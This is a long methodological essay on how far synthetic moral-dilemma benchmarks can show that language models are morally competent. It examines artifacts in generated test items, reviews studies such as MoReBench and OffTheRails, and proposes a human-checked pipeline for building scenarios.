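The daughter on the forum wants to know whether she should trust a chatbot's advice about her mother. A test score bears on that question only through an argument, which researchers seldom write out in full:

1. The model judges the test items well.
2. Judging them well requires moral competence.
3. The items represent the situations the model will meet.
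4. So the model is morally competent.

Each artifact weakens at least one premise.

| Artifact | Premise | Why it weakens the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reference answers | 1 | A model can score well by sharing the generator's mistakes |
| Repeated plots | 1 | 200 items may amount to 20 independent ones, so the score is less certain |
| Lopsided dilemmas | 2 | The model has nothing to weigh |
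| Verdict leakage | 2 | The wording is enough to pick the answer |
| Textbook plots | 2 | The model may remember the answer |
| Options in a model's style | 2 | The model may choose the style and not the action |
| No irrelevant detail | 2 and 3 | Nobody has to find the facts that matter, but users' accounts are full of clutter |
| Missing or softened topics | 3 | The model will meet cases that the test left out |

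Ceiling effects are not in the table because they mainly damage comparisons between models, which is a different conclusion.

A conclusion can be true even when a weak premise fails to support it. A model that tells Maria to talk to David may have relied on the word "honest" in Action A and still be able to judge the case without that word.

The conclusion also depends on the definition of competence. Kilov and colleagues define it as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles. By that definition, a test that only collects written verdicts can measure at most part of moral competence.

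### Good answers and good reasons

In 2026 Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, a team from Google DeepMind and several universities, published a roadmap for testing moral competence in *Nature*. UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, describes the roadmap with comments from co-author Joshua May, a philosopher. The team distinguishes moral performance, giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, giving those answers because of the morally relevant considerations. Most moral tests measure performance, so the team mainly targets premise 2.

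A model that tells Maria to talk to David because she has done the work alone for two years will probably give good advice when another story has the same problem in different words, but a model that is responding to the word "honest" will not. Haas and colleagues therefore write that competence "is likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale".

Google's researchers see several obstacles to measuring moral competence. Tech Edition's *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics* reports that they call one of these the facsimile problem, meaning that a model's answer may only mirror patterns in its training data. That data includes the standard moral questions and commentary on them, so the team wants new questions that a model can't answer well just by guessing what the tester would like to hear. Another obstacle is that models can change,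 and sometimes reverse, their answers when the same question asks for a short open reply instead of a choice from a list.

The team also wants tests to vary both facts that matter and facts that don't. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but not if the lie protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. A competent model should change its verdict when told about the party, but not when told the lie happened on a Tuesday instead of a Monday. The last obstacle is that moral norms differ between cultures. Test design can't solve this, and the team suggests that building tests for particular cultures may take a global effort.

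One could object that we can't see the reasons behind a person's verdict either. We credit people with competence because their verdicts change with the relevant facts over many cases, and the tests that Haas and colleagues propose would check whether models' verdicts do too. But few people have read thousands of discussions of the case they are judging, as a model may have. May doesn't believe that current systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be. The roadmap's more cautious argument shows only that existing tests can't settle the matter.

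### How the field tests models

Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers and found that few had run the kind of tests that Haas and colleagues want. Of these papers, 37 used artificial dilemmas, 24 used staged everyday scenarios, and 14 used real-world cases. Sixty-six fixed their test cases in advance. Only 28 checked whether a model's judgments were consistent across similar scenarios or repeated questions, and none investigated whether the reasons a model gave had produced its verdict. The searches ended in July 2025, so the figures leave out more than a year of later work.

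The survey's sharpest criticism is of pre-highlighting, the practice of giving models cases whose relevant features are already marked out. All but possibly one of the papers did this. The possible exception tested models in text-based games, where they had to pick out the relevant facts themselves. Snoswell and colleagues compare pre-highlighting to doing 99 percent of the work for a model and then grading it on the last 1 percent. The figure is rhetorical, since nobody has measured how the work divides. Results from MORPH-1K suggest that leading models from 2026 can cope with at least some kinds of added clutter.

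Snoswell and colleagues also reject the idea that a hard moral question has one right answer against which to score a model. They would look for four things we expect from reasonable people: verdicts within an acceptable range, adequate reasons for them, consistency across similar cases, and understandable mistakes. This changes premise 1, because "judges well" would no longer mean "agrees with the label". Wrong labels on contested items would also matter less. However, the change would not fix leakage, since a model that follows loaded wording can be consistent and give adequate reasons on every item that leaks.

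### MoReBench

*MoReBench* comes closer to what the survey recommends, because it scores reasoning instead of verdicts. Each of its 1,000 dilemmas has a rubric of at least 20 points. The 53 people who wrote the rubrics had training or professional experience in moral philosophy, and a second expert reviewed each rubric.

Although people wrote the standard for good reasoning, language models appear to have written most or all of the scenarios that the evaluated models reason about. The scenarios about advising people come from *DailyDilemmas*, which GPT-4 wrote. Those about AI systems acting on their own come from *AIRiskDilemmas*, an earlier set by some of the same researchers. The researchers also used prompts to create longer versions of both kinds, with extra factors that make the choice harder. A third group is labeled "Expert Written", but the researchers used prompts to generate its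 final scenarios from experts' cases, which came from ethics literature, student debates and a collection of case studies.

The scenarios in *MoReBench* average 195 words, which leaves more room for competing considerations than the two or three sentences of most generated items. Each is still presented as a dilemma and ends in a choice between two actions. The human rubrics protect the benchmark against wrong labels, but not against pre-highlighting or missing topics.

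Each point on a rubric has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important), and another language model decides whether a response meets it. A response satisfies a positive point by including it and a negative point by avoiding it. The score is

score = weight of the satisfied points / weight of all points, ignoring minus signs

Suppose the rubric for Maria's case has three criteria: the response considers whether David can afford to help (+3), suggests asking Eleanor what she wants (+2), and tells Maria to hide her exhaustion (−3). A response that discusses David's money and recommends an honest talk, but doesn't suggest asking Eleanor what she wants, earns 3 points for meeting the first criterion and 3 for avoiding the third. It scores 6/8, or 75 percent.

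The researchers scored the reasoning that 14 models wrote before answering. On average, it satisfied 81.1 percent of the points about avoiding harm and 47.9 percent of those about logic, according to the paper's table. The paper's text gives 77.5 and 41.5, which don't match the averages of the listed scores. The gap between harm and logic may come partly from the scoring method, since reasoning can satisfy a point about harm by leaving something out but usually has to include something to satisfy a point about logic.

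The scores also had almost no relation to the models' results on tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge, with correlations between −0.25 and 0.22. This could mean that moral reasoning is a separate skill, but with 14 models only a correlation above about 0.53 would be statistically significant. Another explanation is that smaller models often wrote longer reasoning, which had more chances to meet a rubric criterion. When the researchers corrected for length, the largest model scored highest in four of the five families.

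### What a philosopher would score

Satisfying half of a rubric suggests incompetence only if a competent person would satisfy much more. The researchers collected human scores that allow this comparison, though their purpose was to check whether the rubrics favoured one side. They had experts write good analyses of about 500 words for 30 of the cases, with two groups arguing for opposite conclusions. The groups averaged 0.53 and 0.55, which shows that the rubrics didn't favour either side.

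Those figures are harder to compare with the models' because the paper gives two different scales. It describes one on which the worst response gets 0, so a score of 0.53 means that the philosophers satisfied a little over half of their colleagues' rubrics by weight. But the printed formula counts each unsatisfied point as −1, which makes the worst score −1, and 0.53 then means that they satisfied about 77 percent. When Zhu and Lazar scored 13 newer and older models on 500 of the cases, the models' final answers averaged 70.9 percent. The philosophers may therefore have done worse than those models or slightly better. Either way, good analyses by experts fell well short of 100, so a score of 71 doesn't show that a model is 29 points short of competence.

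### The case for the models

Zhu and Lazar use the same dilemmas to make the opposing case. They say that models did poorly because the task didn't draw out what the models know and because the rubrics left out some reasonable analyses. Their evidence for the first claim is the rubric-writing test, in which three frontier models covered 84 to 89 percent of the philosophers' points.

Llama 3.2 3B's score suggested that this test is easy, and two other small models did even better. Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, covered 86.2 percent, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the older Mistral 7B covered 85.7 percent. But when the study's four small models analysed the dilemmas in the ordinary way, they scored only 54 to 58 percent, well behind the frontier models.

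The scoring may have given credit too easily. The judge compared one human point with a model's entire list and answered yes or no on whether anything in the list expressed the same underlying point. Some points would suit almost any dilemma, such as this one from a model's rubric: "Logically connects the identified facts and moral considerations to the proposed course of action." When Zhu and Lazar looked for matches with embeddings instead of a judge, only 53.5 percent of the human concepts had a close counterpart in the models' rubrics. Embeddings can miss points that differ only in wording, so the true figure probably lies between that one and the judge's.

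A simple control would narrow the range: give the judge a rubric that the model wrote for a different dilemma, and see how much of the human rubric it seems to cover. Zhu and Lazar report no such baseline. If the unrelated rubrics covered a share f, the share of the remaining content that a model captured would be

(capture − f) / (1 − f)

If the floor f is 60 percent, Claude Opus 4.6's score drops from 89.0 to 72.5 and Llama's from 86.2 to 65.5. If f is 10 percent, the scores barely change. MORPH-1K used unrelated cases as a floor in this way.

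Zhu and Lazar also found that the models' rubrics had 2.26 times as many unique points as the philosophers'. Nearly half of the models' unique points (2,559 of 5,748) concerned framing or practical wisdom, such as taking concrete steps or connecting reasons to a conclusion. The philosophers' unique points were more often about particular consequences. In one dilemma, a music journalist must decide whether to write an admiring retrospective about a band whose singer faces credible allegations. Only the philosopher noted that another journalist may write the piece anyway and that the rest of the band may be blameless, while only the model suggested consulting an editor. All three points are sensible, but noticing that the bandmates may be blameless requires more attention to this case than suggesting an editor does.

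### Rewriting the rubrics

The second half of the argument concerns the rubrics. The philosophers were instructed to list what most good responses would include, rather than points specific to one line of argument. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 check all 11,450 human-written points against that rule, and Gemini 3.1 Pro review GPT-5.4's proposed changes. They rewrote 44 percent of the points, and the average score of the 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

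Some of the original points do look too narrow. One required a response to explain that refusing medication "leaves your therapist with an unclear path forward", which many good advisers wouldn't mention. The rewritten version requires the response to address the practical implications of declining medication.

Broader points are easier to satisfy, however, so some rise in scores was certain whatever the quality of the reasoning. On the rewritten points, the average for three strong models rose from 58.5 percent to 96.3, and the average for two small ones rose from 54.1 to 94.4. Gemma 3 4B ended within a point of GPT-5.4. With scores this close to the maximum, the test can no longer show whether either model notices what is unusual about a case. The instructions for *MoReBench* also required each point to be specific to its dilemma, which is in tension with the rule about generality. Zhu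 and Lazar enforced generality and lost some specificity. Language models judged which points were too narrow, and the rubrics they write themselves tend to be general.

The rewrite therefore supports only a limited conclusion. The original scores understated how well the models did because some good answers lost credit for omitting something optional, and the new scores may overstate it for the opposite reason. Zhu and Lazar accept that their claim covers only structured dilemmas.

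The two sides of this dispute overlap. Seth Lazar co-wrote both the reanalysis and the survey containing the 99 percent criticism, and his research group, MINT, has published an overview that calls the apparent competence of models largely superficial. Yet in his essay *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, he judges that current systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median person. He also separates analytical competence, the ability to recognise and understand reasons, from practical competence, the disposition to act on them, and says that his group has mostly studied the first. He suggests that doubters take their own dilemmas to a capable model. This avoids the artifacts of generated items, but people describe their dilemmas selectively and may mistake a fluent answer for a wise one.

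### Misleading in both directions

An artifact can make a good score uninformative and can do the same to a bad one. Suppose we think it equally likely that a model is competent or shallow, where a shallow model relies on wording and familiar plots. How far a test should change our minds depends on how often each kind of model would pass it. These figures are invented:

| Test | Competent model passes | Shallow model passes | Chance it is competent after a pass | After a fail |
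|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy items | 95% | 85% | 53% | 25% |
| Untidy items with sound scoring | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Untidy items with faulty scoring | 30% | 20% | 60% | 47% |

The chance that a model is competent after it passes is the first percentage divided by the sum of the two, so for tidy items it is 95/180, or about 53%. Passing the tidy test raises our estimate only slightly. Failing it is serious, because even shallow models usually pass. Failing the third test barely changes our estimate, although that test looks the most demanding.

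Researchers who make items harder can easily produce the case in the third row. They may bury the relevant fact so well that people miss it too, change the facts without changing the label, or score models against the best of several human answers, as Kilov and colleagues did. Researchers can address this by giving the new items to people as well. If a model's score drops from 95 to 70 while a panel of people drops from 95 to 75, the items account for about 20 of the model's 25-point drop.

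### What a synthetic test can support

Generated items can support claims that need fewer premises. The simplest such claim is that a model fails at something obvious, such as stopping for a pedestrian. Premise 3 hardly matters here, because if a model fails the plain version, there is little reason to trust it with a complicated one.

Generated items can also show what changes a model's verdict, as with the two copies of Maria's story that differ only in whether David is rich. The story doesn't have to resemble a real quarrel, because both copies share the same artifacts. For the same reason, a fixed set of items can show whether a new version of a model has become worse.

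A third kind of claim is about which value a model favours given the stated facts. To support such a claim, the scenarios need balanced options and neutral wording. Otherwise, the results will reflect the generator's writing as much as the evaluated model's values.

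## Ways of generating scenarios with fewer artifacts

A model asked only for "a moral dilemma" doesn't reliably produce balanced options and neutral wording, so researchers have tried giving it more material, such as hand-written examples (Scherrer and colleagues) or film synopses (Choi and colleagues). Other methods control the generator more tightly or check its output more strictly. Most of these methods risk adding one artifact while removing another.

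### Filling in a causal template

A language model that writes a whole story can slant it towards one verdict. A template reduces that risk because the model only fills in blanks. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* uses a template to build OffTheRails, a set of 400 items.

They began with a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which. In theirs, someone has the chance to do something with both a good and a harmful result. Three features of the graph can vary:

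1. The harm is either a means to the good result or a side effect.
2. The harm either depends on what the person does or would happen anyway.
3. The person either does the harmful thing or fails to stop someone else from doing it.

With two settings for each feature, every scenario comes in eight versions. For each of 50 scenarios, GPT-4 filled in the opportunity, the good result, the harm, a cause of the harm that the person could prevent and a cause that nobody could. The researchers then joined the pieces into stories. In one, an architect named Noor can renovate a city park, which would temporarily deprive residents of it. Some versions say that residents would not lose the park without her, and others that they would lose it anyway because the city has ordered construction.

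Loaded words do less damage here because the versions share most of their wording. The park is "beloved" in every version, so that word can't explain why people judge one version more harshly than another. The template also makes it less worrying that a model writes the test. As Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues point out in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, a poster about the project, a model can fill in the blanks without being able to solve the finished items.

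The researchers collected human ratings for ten of the 50 scenarios, first to check whether the harms and benefits matched in size. GPT-4 had written a mild and a strong version of each harm and benefit, and 80 people rated them on a seven-point scale. The severe harms were rated 1.42 points worse than the mild ones, but the very good results were only 0.69 points better than the mildly good ones, so the harm grew about twice as much as the benefit. The main experiment used only the mild versions because earlier work had found that severe harm can overshadow other effects.

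In that experiment, 100 people rated on a five-point scale whether the act was permissible and whether the person had intended the harm. They rated an act as less permissible when the harm was avoidable than when it would have happened anyway (by 0.24 points), and when the harm was a means rather than a side effect (by 0.09 points). The researchers report no clear difference between doing harm and failing to prevent it, though their table lists a 0.08-point difference in permissibility in the opposite direction from their prediction. GPT-4 and Claude 2 showed the same two main effects, and their ratings of individual items correlated with people's at 0.44 to 0.58.

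The researchers call the effects rather weak and suggest two reasons. First, the versions in which someone failed to act always involved a second person, such as a colleague of Noor's, so readers may have assumed that someone else would renovate the park if she didn't. Second, some scenarios may still confuse means with side effects. GPT-4 confused them when it wrote both in one reply, so the researchers requested them separately and supervised that stage. But the residents' disappointment does nothing to improve the park, so a philosopher could call it a side effect even in the version that presents it as a means.

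The template's main drawback is that it makes the stories less realistic. Every story states that its character "faces a moral dilemma" and what would have happened otherwise. In the quarrel about Mum's care, Paul and his sister might argue about whether he would do more if she did less. OffTheRails can therefore show which facts change a verdict, but it can't test whether a model finds those facts itself.

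### A grid and three judges

One remedy for repeated plots is to decide in advance how the scenarios should differ. MORPH-1K does this with moral concerns and social settings. *Me, Myself, and π*, which tests whether models can predict their own choices, used every combination of six moral conflicts, five relationships, five settings and five complications, 750 in all. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a dilemma for each combination. One combination might be loyalty against truth, between siblings, at work, with an irreversible decision.

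To remove lopsided dilemmas, the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kimi K2 and Grok 4.1 Fast how likely they were to choose each option. They averaged five answers from each judge and compared the three averages using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the measure that ClarifyDelphi's makers used to compare two verdicts. They kept a dilemma if its divergence was above 0.2, which left 196 of the 750. These invented cases show what that rule does:

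| Probability that each judge chooses option A | Divergence (bits) | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 90%, 90% | 0 | No |
| 50%, 50%, 50% | 0 | No |
| 70%, 50%, 30% | 0.08 | No |
| 90%, 90%, 10% | 0.48 | Yes |

A dilemma that leaves all three judges evenly torn scores zero, just like one with an obvious answer. The filter keeps dilemmas on which confident judges disagree, and sometimes they will disagree because one judge misread the story.

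Disagreement among models is also a poor substitute for disagreement among people, as the survey by Mitic and colleagues showed. Labels collected for *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) support this. Human annotators gave the same label 88.1 percent of the time, and the frontier models agreed with one another even more often. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 also matched the human majority on 88 to 89 percent of items, although models and people gave different moral grounds.

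Adding weaker models to the panel would produce more disagreement, but the filter would then keep many items only because a weaker model got them wrong. In the same study, Gemma 12B matched the annotators on only 50.5 percent of the items about utilitarianism, where the frontier models did well.

The filter was reasonable for its original purpose, which was to find dilemmas without a standard answer so that a model couldn't predict its own choice by recalling what everyone says. But testing moral judgment requires knowing where people disagree, and the researchers report no human votes on the 196 dilemmas.

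### Dilemmas from novels

Another way to avoid a generator's favourite plots is to borrow plots from people. For *Consistency Is Not Validity*, Gemma 4 31B read four novels by Hugo, Austen, Melville and Dostoevsky and summarised each dilemma it found in three to five sentences. It also translated each one into logical statements: a premise P and two duties, D₁ and D₂. A logic solver, a program that determines whether a set of statements can all be true together, then checked three things:

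1. P and D₁ can both hold.
2. P and D₂ can both hold.
3. P, D₁ and D₂ can't all hold.

To pass, a dilemma must let the person fulfil either duty but not both, which rules out an easy compromise. Of the 185 dilemmas from the novels, 156 passed (84 percent), compared with 101 of the first 130 invented dilemmas (78 percent). This gap could be chance. In 20 of the 29 failures, the person could have fulfilled both duties.

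The check is weaker than it sounds because it tests only the logical statements, not the story. The researchers prompted Gemma to make the duties contradict each other where possible, for instance by writing "X" and "not X". Even Maria's one-sided case would pass if one duty were to ask David for help and the other were not to ask him. The researchers acknowledge that their statements can't express that one duty outweighs another. The sample dilemma in their prompt would fail the check because its premise is that a man has stolen bread, so the duty not to steal it can't hold.

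The dilemmas taken from novels weren't clearly more varied either. The researchers compared samples of 25 dilemmas using the Vendi score, which uses embeddings to estimate the effective number of different texts in a set. With three different embedding models, the literary dilemmas scored 4.4, 7.0 and 3.3, and the invented ones scored 6.5, 8.0 and 3.8. The literary dilemmas were slightly more varied on a second measure, but the margins of error overlapped. Nearly half of them came from *Les Misérables*, which may explain the lack of variety.

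The researchers used both sets to train a small model to argue about dilemmas, and the source made little difference. With either set, the model learned to state its verdicts more firmly and became more consistent when the options were swapped. The version trained on invented dilemmas gave indirect advice 5.6 percentage points more often. It also sided with the narrator of a quarrel 4.6 points more often, but the source may not be the reason, because another version trained on the novels, with one setting changed, also did so more often (by 3.7 points). The researchers trained each version only once.

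Literary dilemmas have another problem as test items, because a model may know how the novel ends and what critics thought of the hero's choice. The researchers warn that the dilemmas may also reflect nineteenth-century views of class, gender and religion. Gemma wrote the summaries, so even the dilemmas from Hugo are in a model's prose, apart from one quoted passage each.

### Forum posts as seeds

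Posts on advice forums supply problems people say they have faced, including topics that a generator might avoid. Aijaz, Batra and colleagues collected 13,576 such cases from 28 sections of Reddit for *Moral Compass*. A language model extracted the main features of each case, such as the action, its consequences and the writer's intention, mostly in fewer than five words. It then wrote a summary of under 50 words from those features. The team also had a model write new cases by slightly changing details of the real ones, such as how long a consequence lasts.

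The summaries have no slang, grammatical errors or explicit language, which the researchers wanted. A summary of the post about Mum in this style might read:

> A woman reduces her working hours to care for her elderly mother. She asks her brother, who lives in another city, to cover her lost pay. He and his wife object. She could have continued without payment.

The summary describes a real quarrel but leaves out the boiler and the three years' free rent. It is as tidy as a scenario invented by a model, and its prose is as uniform, because a model decided which facts mattered before writing it. A full retelling, like those in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, keeps more of the original.

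Eight ethicists compared the model's work with the originals for 32 cases, about one in 400, and generally approved of it. Aijaz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't confirm whether any post is true. Exaggeration is a smaller problem for a moral test than for a survey of family life, since a made-up quarrel can still be a good test item. The researchers also released the raw posts for anyone who wants the unedited text.

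### Building hard problems and discarding easy ones

When models score near the top of a test, researchers are tempted to keep only the items that models get wrong. *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation* (Patel, Reddy and Bahdanau, 2025) combines this filter with a way to build harder problems. Its method, CHASE, starts from a simple problem with a known answer and hides parts of the solution in the surrounding text. For example, a maths problem that asks how many pens Jack has is extended to say that Jill has three times as many, and then asks only about Jill. Other models check each step, and the pipeline discards steps that fail.

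The team then ran GPT-4o mini on the finished problems. They discarded half of the document questions that it answered correctly twice and about three quarters of the maths problems that it solved. The best of the 15 models they tested scored 63 percent on the document questions, 38 percent on a programming task and 65 percent on the maths problems, which used only school arithmetic.

To test whether the building method mattered, Patel and colleagues also prompted a model directly for hard problems and applied the same filter. Three leading models scored 73 to 81 percent on those document questions and 83 to 89 percent on the maths problems. The researchers checked all 100 maths problems and found that 34 were faulty. So the building method produced harder problems than prompting and filtering alone.

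Much of the difficulty still came from the filter, which reduced about 1,500 maths problems to 500. GPT-4o mini scored 48 percent on those 500, and the rounded figures imply that it had solved some 80 to 90 percent of the original set.

Patel and colleagues admit that some of their problems use unnatural or confusing language. A filter of this kind makes that worse, because a model is more likely to fail a garbled problem than a clear one. It also keeps items with wrong reference answers. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 moral items with two options each, 50 of them with the wrong reference answer, and the model used as a filter judges 90 percent of all cases correctly:

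| Filter | Items left | Share with a wrong reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 5% |
| Discard half of the items that the model "gets right" | 570 | 8% |
| Discard all of the items that the model "gets right" | 140 | 32% |

This problem is worse with more accurate models. If the model judged 98 percent of cases correctly, discarding every item where its answer matched the reference answer would leave 68 items, 72 percent of which would have a wrong reference answer.

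Older work on language tests raises two more objections to filtering against a model. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) warns that such filtering can remove whole skills that the task requires but the model has already mastered, and that it tends to reduce variety. It suggests keeping an ordinary test for regular use and holding occasional contests in which people try to stump several systems. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) examines whether the choice of model biases the resulting test, and finds that such tests are harder but have drawbacks.

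Difficulty improves a moral test only when it comes from the moral problem, for example from reasons that nearly balance or facts scattered through a long account. Models also fail because of bad labels, strange wording and missing facts, and the failure rate doesn't show which cause is responsible. Other models can catch many faulty arithmetic problems before the set is filtered for difficulty, but they have no answer to check in a moral scenario where people split 16 to 14 over whether a character should pay.

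Two other parts of CHASE could still help with moral items. CHASE checks one small step at a time, which is easier than judging a whole problem. For the document questions, it also adds text that answers similar questions, and another model checks that none of this text is relevant to the actual question. Such details would be harder to ignore than the passing trains and barking dogs in the vignettes that Kilov and colleagues used.

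### Checking that an edit leaves the verdict alone

Rewording meant to be neutral and added detail can both change the moral problem by accident. Even text that only spells out the options can affect a model's decision. Shafiei and colleagues asked models to decide 100 everyday dilemmas with and without a description of each option's consequences, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the same decision both ways in 84 of them.

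The usual safeguard is to check that the verdict is the same for both versions of a scenario. People should give that verdict, and the item should stay if their votes are about the same for both. If researchers instead discard every item on which an evaluated model's verdict changes, they discard the evidence that wording or clutter affects the model.

A small panel can detect only large changes in a single item. With 30 people judging each version of an evenly divided item, chance alone can produce a gap of about 25 percentage points. Smaller effects can be detected if they are consistent across many items. Over 200 items, the same panels would reveal an average shift of about two points towards one verdict.

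### The care example, step by step

Nobody appears to have combined all these checks for moral scenarios. Here is how they might work for the quarrel about Mum:

1. **Seed.** The researcher privately collects real quarrels about caring for a parent, with permission to use them. One volunteer, here called Helen, writes something like the forum post, and two readers separately list its facts. If the lists differ, the researcher asks Helen. If people could recognise her even with the names changed, or the set already has a quarrel with the same plot, the researcher looks for another seed.

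2. **Draft.** A generator that isn't among the evaluated models turns the list into a story. It gets no verdict and no answer options. A reader then checks the story against the list one fact at a time. The draft goes back if a fact is missing or the generator has added one, such as a well-paid job for Paul.

3. **Neutral rewrite.** An editor replaces loaded words with the facts behind them. "Helen selflessly gave up a day's pay" becomes "Helen dropped to four days a week in January, though nobody had asked her to." The rewrite goes back if the reader can no longer find every fact. The result might be:

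> Helen's mother is 81 and hasn't used the stairs since a fall in November. Helen lives twelve minutes away and goes round most days to do the shopping, tablets and bins. She dropped to four days a week at work in January, though nobody had asked her to. Her brother Paul lives in Leeds, rings on Sundays and paid £2,300 for their mother's boiler. After her divorce, Helen lived at their mother's for three years without paying rent. At Easter she told Paul that if he couldn't do weekends, he should cover the pay she loses. Was she wrong to ask?

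4. **Added detail.** The editor adds clutter, preferably from Helen's own account, such as the cat that needs a vet. Two readers say whether each detail could give anyone a reason to change sides. If either reader thinks so, the detail comes out. The boiler would fail this test, which is why it belongs with the facts.

5. **Leakage test.** Twenty people see only the descriptive words and the final question, and guess which answer the writer favours. If 15 or more pick the same answer, the item goes back to the editor. Chance would produce that result about one time in 25. The researcher also looks for patterns across the whole set. In 64 of the 100 dilemmas that Shafiei and colleagues used, the person described was in the wrong and the right action was not the one that benefited them. A model could do well on such a set just by siding against the main character.

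6. **Human vote.** Thirty new people judge the story without the clutter and another 30 judge it with the clutter. They can also answer that they need to know more. The item goes back to the editor if the clutter moves the vote by more than 25 points, and to Helen if several people ask for the same missing fact, such as whether Paul could afford to pay. If 29 of 30 agree, the item joins the clear cases. Editing it until people split would bring back the problem with difficulty filters, because contrived details and confusing wording can split a vote too.

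7. **Style control.** A person writes the same story from the list of facts, without seeing the generated version, and another 30 people judge it. If their votes differ clearly from those on the generated version, the two versions probably don't tell the same story, and both go back to be checked against the list. If only the evaluated models' verdicts differ, the item stays, because the researcher has learned that style affects those models.

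No item is sent back because an evaluated model found it easy or hard. The method needs about 110 human answers per item, or 22,000 for a set of 200. Checking a random sample of 30 finished items would take 3,300 answers, but even if all 30 passed, up to about one in ten of the others could still be faulty.
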